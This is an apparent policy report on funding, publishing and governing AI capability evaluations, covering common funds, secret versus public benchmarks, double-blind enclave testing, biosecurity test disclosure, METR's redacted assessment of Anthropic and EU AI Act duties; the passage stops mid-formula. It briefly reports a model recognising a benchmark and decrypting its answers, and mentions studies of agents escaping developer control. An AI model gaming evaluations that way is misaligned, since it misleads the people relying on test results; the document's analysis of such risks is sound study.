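A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing what it tests, seeing the questions, softening the conclusions or offering the hope of more work. A common fund would reduce all four kinds of influence but not eliminate them.

| Channel | What a common fund would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | The developer no longer sets the evaluator's task | The developer may still decide which version of the model the evaluator gets |
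| Access to items | The fund can own the questions and keep the answers secret | The developer may record the questions when its computers run the model |
| Tone of conclusions | The developer can't hold back payment over the wording | The developer may still be able to review or redact the report |
| Hope of repeat work | The developer no longer picks the evaluator | The evaluator may still want a job, other business or future access |

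A test can also favor some models when no developer has influenced it. Wohnig, Cheng and their co-authors argue that Humanity's Last Exam unfairly lowered five chosen models' scores compared with any new model's, because its organizers kept only questions that those five had failed. A fund that built its tests this way would have the same problem.

The tone of a report is probably the hardest thing to police, because a lenient report can be accurate in every detail. An evaluator might put a worrying result in an appendix, or call a 30% success rate "limited." Publishing the full results would help, because readers could then judge them for themselves. A fund wouldn't remove an evaluator's other ties to the industry, such as donors with shares in AI companies or Accenture's business selling Claude. Epoch AI invests in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

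The biggest gap in independent funding is that evaluators still depend on developers for access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need, and so largely control what outsiders can assess and publish. As long as developers can choose whether to grant access, evaluators have a reason to be tactful, regardless of who pays them.

A regulator with legal powers can make a company pay for an evaluation without letting it choose the evaluator, and this doesn't require a common fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank by an outside expert, called a "skilled person," appoint the expert itself, and make the bank pay. An AI regulator could do the same, with a fixed fee and repeat checks like those in Gujarat. If who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays, this would bring most of the benefit of a common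 fund with less administration.

### A trial with AI evaluators

Nobody knows whether choosing matters more than paying, because the Gujarat trial changed both at once. The FrontierMath and Arena cases don't help, since neither compares evaluators who tested the same model under different payment systems. A new trial could separate the two by dividing AI evaluations at random into four groups:

- The developer picks the evaluator and pays.
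- The developer picks the evaluator and a fund pays.
- The organizers assign an evaluator at random and the developer pays.
- The organizers assign an evaluator at random and a fund pays.

Every evaluator would get the same fee, deadline and access to the model. Each would work in more than one group, so the organizers could compare the same evaluator's reports under different conditions, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests without knowing the first team's findings or who had paid for them.

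Repeating a test is less conclusive for AI than for pollution, because two competent teams may get different results from the same model. The organizers could therefore also include some models in which they had planted a weakness or dangerous capability, and see who reported it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills in a similar way, by mixing simulated cases into routine work. Readers who didn't know the group could also compare each report's summary with its full results, to measure differences in tone.

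The organizers would need to decide in advance what counts as leniency. A lenient evaluator reports too high a score on a test of useful skills, but too low a score on a test for help with biological weapons.

The small number of leading models would limit what such a trial could show. Suppose four companies each release six models a year and evaluators test each model for four dangers, making 96 evaluations. Suppose evaluators wrongly clear a model 29% of the time when the developer pays and 6% when a fund does, about the same difference as in Gujarat. A one-year trial would then have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were half as large, the trial would have to run for more than four years to have an 80% chance of detecting it. These estimates are optimistic because four tests of the same model aren't fully independent.

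A short trial would also be a poor test of whether the hope of repeat work changes evaluators' findings, because they would know the arrangement was about to end. And the companies that volunteered might be the ones least worried about the results. A government could avoid this self-selection by making participation compulsory. Illinois, for example, could change its audit law so that the state assigned some auditors at random.

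## Whether test questions should be published, and whether more hard tests do harm

An evaluator that no developer can influence still has to decide what to publish. Developers can train on any questions it posts, but outsiders can't check its scores if it keeps everything secret. Funders also have to decide whether to pay for more hard public tests. Some people who worry about AI think these tests speed up its development, and a few tests could help someone build a weapon.

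### Open questions and open procedures

The owner of a test can publish its questions and answers, its procedure, or both. The procedure includes who wrote the questions, how the owner scores answers, who paid, and how the owner checks for contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that publishing the questions wears a test out, while publishing the procedure helps keep it valid.

The argument uses the paper's equation for a test's validity, Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · Bₜ + A, where δ is the loss rate and A is what new questions add. Leaks and tuning, z, raise δ, and the owner's accountability, a, raises A. Call openness about questions τ₁ and openness about procedure τ₂. Esposito and Zhang assume that τ₁ raises z and that τ₂ raises a, so

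∂Bₜ₊₁/∂τ₁ = −(∂δ/∂z) · (∂z/∂τ₁) · Bₜ < 0

∂Bₜ₊₁/∂τ₂ = (∂A/∂a) · (∂a/∂τ₂) > 0

Both signs follow directly from the assumptions, which leave out some real effects. Publishing questions lets outsiders find mistakes, which are common in hard tests. If the model included this effect, publishing questions would also raise A. Publishing the procedure can do harm too, because a developer that knows exactly how a test combines its results can tune its AI system to the formula.

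Suppose a secret test loses 30% of its validity each year and gains 0.3 units from new questions, so that its validity settles at 0.3/0.3 = 1. If publishing the questions doubled the loss rate to 60%, validity would settle at 0.5. Outside scrutiny of the published questions would then have to double the value of each year's additions, to 0.6, just to bring validity back to 1.

There is good evidence that questions become less useful as a test after they are published. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributed the decision to drop the benchmark to leaks into training data and flawed tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a public test of web research had spread online, and that the model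 sometimes recognized the test and decrypted its answers. The claim that open procedures keep a test valid is plausible, but it has much less direct evidence.

Esposito and Zhang want rules for companies that use benchmark scores to show they are obeying a regulation. The companies would have to disclose how difficult the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and how they were paid, and when the test was last substantially updated.

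### Secret questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend a similar hybrid. They would keep a benchmark's content private, such as its questions and answer keys, and publish its design, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI tests, because a developer that runs its model on its own computers receives every question in full and could record it, whereas a student remembers only a little of an exam. Scale AI tries to deal with this on its SEAL leaderboards by excluding models that may already have seen the questions.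 But Scale AI also sells training data, so its customers' models may have been trained on similar tasks. Outsiders can take that into account only if they know who runs the test and what else that organization sells.

Economic theory gives another reason not to tell developers exactly how they will be scored. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of scoring weights and picks one at random. A developer that doesn't know whether coding or honesty will count for more has a reason to improve both. This can work better than revealing the chosen weights in advance if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

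The proposal is unclear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues would hide the formula that combines results, and they criticize Arena for having a public formula that developers can optimize for. Elsewhere, though, they say scoring criteria should be published. If the formula's weights stay secret, nobody outside can tell whether the owner changed them to please a customer. The owner could give the weights to an auditor before the test and publish them afterwards, so that developers would not know them in advance and any change could be detected.

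Supporters of full openness reply that keeping any part of a test secret favors people with special access, and that the way to deal with contamination is to keep adding questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that secret tests make it harder to see why a score changed. They also don't stop a developer from privately testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result.

### Checking a test without seeing its questions

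Outsiders can learn a lot about a secret test from its retired or unused questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, keeps its live questions private but publishes its methods and results. Its makers also plan to release 10 to 20 unused grammar questions per language. Another team could follow the same instructions to write its own set. If the two sets ranked models very differently, one of them would need investigating.

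Delayed publication allows a fuller check. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRoll, which keeps its questions secret until the evaluation, then posts them so that anyone can look for wrong answers and rerun the test. A new set replaces them, perhaps every six months. ArxivRoll also compares each model's scores on public and private questions in the same subject. A model that gets 80% on public mathematics questions and 60% on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the public ones. *Know2Guess* (2026) similarly recommends combining a public set for auditing with a hidden set that its owner refreshes and later releases.

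Regular release is expensive for hard tests because the owner has to replace the whole set each time. At the $5 million per evaluation that IFP budgeted, two new sets a year would cost $10 million. ArxivRoll can afford regular release because it generates its questions automatically.

A newer method protects the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

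1. One party rents a computer with a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that the cloud provider can't read it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both parties compare with the software they agreed to.
3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions. Each party approves the code, with secret parts blacked out and limited to functions that can't send data outside.
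4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The party that pays for the enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges. This is useful for funding, because a developer could pay for the computing without seeing any of the questions.

Google DeepMind announced the first pilot in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. It worked with MLCommons and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own secret prompts.

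The evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so they couldn't inspect all of it, and Google's own services checked the enclave's signature. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted it. The pilot also used only one chip, while the largest models need many.

The extra computing may not be a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review take more effort. An earlier prototype, in *Attestable Audits* (2025), cost about 22 times as much as running a model normally on a graphics chip, because its enclave used ordinary processors. Neither system can show outsiders that the questions are good, so the owner still has to publish its procedure.

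### A simulation of secret tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates what happens when benchmarks go private. Three of its four authors also worked on the hybrid proposal, and the results complicate their case for secrecy.

The simulation has six AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 40 monthly rounds. Each company's model has a separate level of ability in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise. Each month, companies decide how to spend their budgets, and customers, funders, a regulator and the media respond. In one version, language models make the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator. In another, everyone follows fixed rules.

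The main result is the gap between a model's published score on a benchmark and how well the model satisfies the users whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures. In the language-model version, switching from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. The gap widened in all ten runs on the other three, which were Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning.

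The explanation is that a benchmark's secret questions don't measure quite the same mix of abilities as its public ones. The change in score is

Δscore = Σ abilityₖ × (secret weightₖ − public weightₖ)

Suppose a model scores 40 on knowledge questions and 70 on reasoning questions. On a public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, it scores 50.5. If the secret version is split evenly, the model scores 55, although it is no better at medicine. If the public score already overstated the model's ability, the secret score overstates it by 4.5 points more. If the public test is instead 65% reasoning, an even split in the secret version lowers the score from 59.5 to 55.

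Clinical Reasoning widened because it depends mainly on knowledge, and the companies had put more effort into reasoning, which the benchmarks as a whole rewarded.

The simulation is therefore weaker evidence about secrecy than it first seems. The researchers chose the weights, and how they change when a benchmark goes private, as a rough stand-in for contamination and other differences between public and secret questions. When the secret questions kept the public weights, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs. In the fixed-rule version, 93 to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently. Very little came from companies changing what they built, which is one of the main things secrecy is supposed to affect.

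The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks and users. When the fixed-rule version started with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened. When the researchers measured satisfaction only among users who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and haven't tested whether any real benchmark behaves this way. The simulation does suggest that the owner of a secret test should publish evidence that the questions measure the skills they are meant to measure.

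### Whether public tests speed up AI

In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (EV means expected value), Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether benchmarks do more good than harm. Michael Dickens replied that the biggest harm is faster AI development, because benchmarks make progress more visible to investors and help companies learn how to build more powerful systems. Nick Laing added that clear targets encourage companies to race for first place. Both doubted that a bad result would make governments act. Dickens pointed out that companies had released models even after finding that they might have crossed thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

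IFP's observation that abilities improve once a test is widely used supports this view only weakly. AI models have been improving at most things, so a rising score doesn't show that the test caused the improvement.

Developers also buy huge numbers of private tasks to train on. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training material outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the next year. At $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 tasks, so a public test with 500 questions would add 0.1% to the total. A famous test can still have more influence than its size suggests, because companies compete over the score.

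Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) is the most detailed defense of sharing information about AI capabilities. Christiano had helped set up ARC Evals, which later became METR, so he was defending work he had encouraged. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times larger than the harm from faster progress. He argued that people inside AI companies already know roughly what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also expected clear evidence to influence governments and companies' safety policies more than investors, who were already enthusiastic.

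Part of Christiano's argument is weaker now than when he made it. He guessed that speeding up AI agents by one day in 2023 would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would have used up some of the easy improvements. He thought an extra day later on, when AI is more powerful, would be worth about twice as much, so the loss and the gain would cancel out. But he noted that the later gain would be smaller, or even negative, in areas that already attract heavy investment, as AI agents now do. However, heavy investment also means that one more public test probably makes less difference to the pace of progress.

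*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects to justifying work that advances AI by saying that somebody else would soon do it anyway. This is a fair warning to a funder planning, for example, a test of how well AI can do AI research, because developers badly want to improve at that. It applies less to a test of whether models help with biological weapons, because no developer gains customers by raising that score.

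Keeping the questions secret while publishing the scores would make a test harder to train on, but investors and rival developers could still read the scores. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled races to develop a risky technology and found that knowing how capable rivals are can help or hurt. A developer that wrongly thinks it is behind may cut corners to catch up, and public scores would correct the mistake. But scores can also show that two rivals are nearly level, which gives both a reason to hurry.

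The case against public tests seems strongest for commercially valuable skills that developers don't yet test well themselves. It is a poor reason not to fund tests of dangerous capabilities, though those tests have a different problem.

### Tests that could help someone cause harm

A test of dangerous knowledge can leak some of that knowledge through its questions and answers. Even a score can be an "attention hazard," meaning it alerts people with bad intentions to something they hadn't considered.

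The risk varies a lot between tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), researchers have also used it to check methods for removing such knowledge from models, so publishing it has helped with defense.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, which contains more sensitive material. It tests whether language models will design potentially harmful proteins, and gives each design a pass or fail. Somebody could misuse those results to pick out the most promising designs, so the benchmark's makers published the evaluation code but review each request for the prompts and the trained classifier. They released none of the designs that passed.

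*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, withholds only its prompt about evading screening. The charitable funders Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for it, and major AI companies already use it before releasing models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI can help people with little biology training perform as well as experts. The paper acknowledges that this result could draw attention to possible misuse, but it was published because hiding the result would have made safeguards harder to prepare.

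Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities may need more protection than the test questions do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that even competitors share an interest in some research on dangerous-capability tests, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous behavior out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a practical compromise for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Developers who follow their checklist publish how many questions a test has, how they scored it, which model version they tested, which safeguards were on and how human experts performed. They also publish a sample question and answer, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body, such as a government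 AI institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but don't have to rely on the developer alone.

### What each choice means for funding

The owner of a test can charge only for what it keeps back, so deciding what to publish also narrows down who might pay.

| Kind of test | What to publish | Likely payers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software, practice questions and tests with cheap new questions | Everything | Governments, foundations, companies seeking publicity |
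| Hard tests of useful skills | Procedure, scores and retired questions | Developers and customers, through fees |
| Tests whose questions or methods could help an attacker | Procedure where safe, and which models the institute tested, when and for what | Taxpayers or a compulsory levy on developers |

Full publication suits tests that are cheap to replace or valuable mainly because other researchers can reuse them. These tests need grants or a sponsor that benefits in some other way.

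A secret pool of questions suits hard tests of coding, law or office work, where the owner can charge for scoring. The owner may be tempted to sell the questions to one developer instead. Barber and Denain were told that exclusive deals for training tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so a seller needs four or five non-exclusive customers to match one exclusive deal. A grant could make up the difference in return for an open procedure and the release of old questions. Developers that pay should get scores but no early look at the questions, which is more protection than FrontierMath had.

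Government custody makes sense for a few tests, such as those involving classified weapons knowledge or unusually effective ways of bypassing safeguards. Customers can't judge these tests before paying, and most donors couldn't lawfully see what they had funded. A foundation can still support tests like ABC-Bench, where holding back one prompt is enough. A government could fund the most sensitive tests through a levy on developers, but it would have to keep control of the questions itself.

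## What the public and regulators lose when evaluations are private or unfunded

Keeping a weapons test's questions secret protects people. But companies and governments also withhold results that would help nobody build a weapon, and some evaluations never happen because nobody pays for them. The losses are easiest to see in a case where a company showed an outside evaluator more than usual and then limited what the evaluator could publish.

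### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. A company whose models help build better ones might improve them faster and faster, leaving outsiders less time to find out what each new model can do.

METR's staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

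Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main number METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Based on the benchmarks alone, Anthropic might have barely sped up or might have nearly tripled its pace.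 METR's conclusion also draws on evidence that readers can't see.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found no shortage of computing or data holding Anthropic back. AI couldn't yet do the most important parts of training a model on its own, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life."

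Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

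Earlier in the year, METR had studied whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. The companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text. The difference probably comes from the subject, since the November assessment was about what makes a company's models improve, which is what its competitors most want to know.

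### Old tests stop registering progress

Anthropic used to test more directly whether AI could speed up its research, by giving its models research tasks and checking whether they passed. But in November 2025, a critic quoted in *wunan's shortform*, an online discussion, pointed out that all these tests were close to saturation by Anthropic's own account. By August 2026 the best of them had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report of the same name. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less conviction in the blogger's view.

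A company that has run out of tests can ask its staff how much AI helps them. In late 2025, Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median speedup of two times and a mean of over three. The company later reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. In October 2026, employees voting by emoji in informal polls estimated that their best internal model gave them about a twelvefold gain.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the fourfold figure might mean. On one reading, Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. The essay describes that as very unlikely.

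Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would overstate how much faster the models improve. Suppose half the time in a research project is staff work and half is waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times faster, a project that took 100 days now takes 50/12 + 50, or about 54 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic lacked the information too, so secrecy didn't cause this failure. The company needed research tasks hard enough to tell its newest models apart, and the existing ones were no longer hard enough. A public set of such tasks would have helped both Anthropic and outside observers.

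### Outsiders can't repeat the results

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. An ordinary reader could have spotted some of these weaknesses but could not have rerun the tests.

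Rerunning the analysis matters because small choices can change the result. When Anthropic analyzed its progress up to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had to choose the point where the trend changed. Growth on its index rose by a factor of 1.9 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the change was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 (from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year) if it was placed at Opus 4.6. Researchers with the underlying scores can try both points and check whether the scores are right.

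In November, METR's readers were in a worse position because most of the key evidence was missing. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." METR has earned some trust, but its own staff disagreed about the conclusion, and a second team might have weighed the evidence differently. In the Gujarat trial, engineers caught false pollution reports by repeating the auditors' readings, but no outsider can check METR's conclusion that way.

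### Developers choose what to report

The November assessment gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what a company told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

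A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement could be correct and still give readers the wrong impression. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic had a reason for caution, since it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public report didn't include the estimate or the reason.

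The wording affects how people judge the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the investigation, went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her reading. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

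The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. Outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier, and finding it led the company to revise one of its past judgments about chemical and biological risks.

Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the private report. If it had refused, nobody outside the company could have criticized the difference between the private and public versions. Unfortunately, developers have an incentive not to let evaluators compare private and public documents, because the ones that do are the ones that get caught. Such comparisons are rare because developers run 68% of the evaluations cited in their system cards themselves.

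### Scores from different firms aren't comparable

METR found that progress had become 1.9 times as fast based on Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times as fast based on models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case the combined figure could be the misleading one.

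How worried we should be depends on which of these explanations is right, and the public data aren't enough to tell. Anthropic's index uses some internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores aren't exactly comparable with Epoch AI's. Other companies have their own internal tests, scaffolds and token budgets. A regulator that received a confidential report from every developer might still not be able to tell which model was the most capable.

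Running one test in the same way on every model would solve much of this problem at modest cost. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000. A suite hard enough for AI research would cost far more to build and run, but still much less than the losses from needlessly delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. No developer can provide this comparison alone, because it can't test its competitors' unreleased models.

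### Models that never leave the company

A public benchmark can include only models that its operator can access. METR dated each of Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could start using it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump, with Mythos, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. That account no longer fits once the internal models are included. The estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

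A model can affect the world before its release, or without ever being released, if a company uses it to write code, run experiments or design its successor. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written exchange between a member of the UK Parliament and a Foreign Office minister, concerns Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. If a developer keeps using a model it has decided not to sell, customers are safe from it, but it still affects the company's own research.

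To close this gap, somebody has to test the model inside the company, or the company has to run the test and let an outsider check the result. Funding a bigger public benchmark wouldn't close it. Even when release is near, an evaluator may get to do very little, as when METR ran only a few tasks on Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Anthropic's reasons and Parliament's request

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to hand over METR's full report or justify each redaction separately, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

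Anthropic refused a week later. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's UK and Irish business, explained the redactions in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter that Parliament has published. White wrote that they all removed commercially sensitive information "which could accelerate other AI developers." White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made similar points in public.

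This is a serious reason, and not only for Anthropic's shareholders. If a report revealed which changes to training had doubled a company's pace, competitors could copy them and dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner everywhere. Christiano's case for sharing information was mainly about what models can do, not how companies build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up would have worked against that.

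But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An outsider can't tell how much of the missing evidence is dangerous to share and how much is only commercially valuable. METR could name the categories it had to leave out, but Mowshowitz points out that one of them was its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers need that analysis to judge whether progress is likely to accelerate further.

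The argument is weaker against sharing the report privately. Byrne (2026) replied to White's letter the same day, accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A committee could leak it, and politicians don't usually handle AI companies' trade secrets. Those risks justify secure reading rooms and a short list of readers, but White offered neither in the letter.

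### What embedded evaluators can publish

Parliament was asking for evidence from a one-off investigation. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced longer arrangements with evaluators who work inside the company. The table compares the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 with those OpenAI announced in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with the most access | Six METR staff, with access like an employee's | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
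| Who decides whether to publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators, who publish independently |
| What the company can do first | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not part of these agreements |

Both companies give up the power to suppress a whole report, which is a real improvement on the contracts that Brundage and colleagues described, but both can still remove evidence from it. Even a redaction that is "narrow," Anthropic's word, can remove the most important number in a report. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything an evaluator sees inside OpenAI.

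Delay also makes a report less current. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, then after a two-month delay the latest models will be able to handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as those in the report. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request to delay.

METR's right to say that something important is missing is therefore valuable. Without it, the November report would have looked like a rather thin case for a dramatic conclusion, and Byrne's committee wouldn't have known what to ask for. An evaluator with that right can stop a company from making a weak public case look complete, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

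### European law depends on working tests

A benchmark that is no longer informative can weaken the EU's AI Act even if every company obeys the law. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can add other models, and it considers benchmark results, among other things, when deciding whether to do so.

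Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." They must also attack their own models to look for weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. A developer could run a respected but saturated test and report the results honestly without learning whether its newest model is more dangerous than the last.

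Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise more detailed work. They set out in advance which levels of risk they would accept, evaluate each model against them and send a report to the AI Office. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions that depend on the supply of tests and testers:

- A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. One way to show this involves comparing their scores on simple benchmarks. On a saturated benchmark, a more dangerous model could match the older one's score.
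- A developer can also go ahead if it has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. If nobody pays to train and keep evaluators, this exception will apply more often.

The AI Office can obtain a lot of evidence without publishing it. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's evaluation records and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code. These powers took effect in August 2026, and a company that obstructs them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

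Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets. The code asks developers to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive details. So the AI Office could probably obtain much of the evidence that Anthropic refused to give Byrne, at least if it concerned a model on the European market, but others might not see it.

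The law is less clear about models that a company never releases. The Act's preamble exempts a model used for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether those duties apply to an unreleased model that mainly does AI research.

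### Why a late test can't warn anyone

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI has pointed out that abilities expensive to test at first soon become cheap to use. The first model with a new skill may need a lot of computing power for each attempt, so an evaluator needs a large budget to measure the skill, and so does an attacker who wants to use it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge and mathematics tests fell 5- to 10-fold each year. At that rate, an attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 a year from now.

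The ability also spreads to models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI put these models six to seven months behind the leading ones on cyber skills. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, judged that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders in general performance at release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards.

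The warning that a new public test provides can be written as

W = L + s − D

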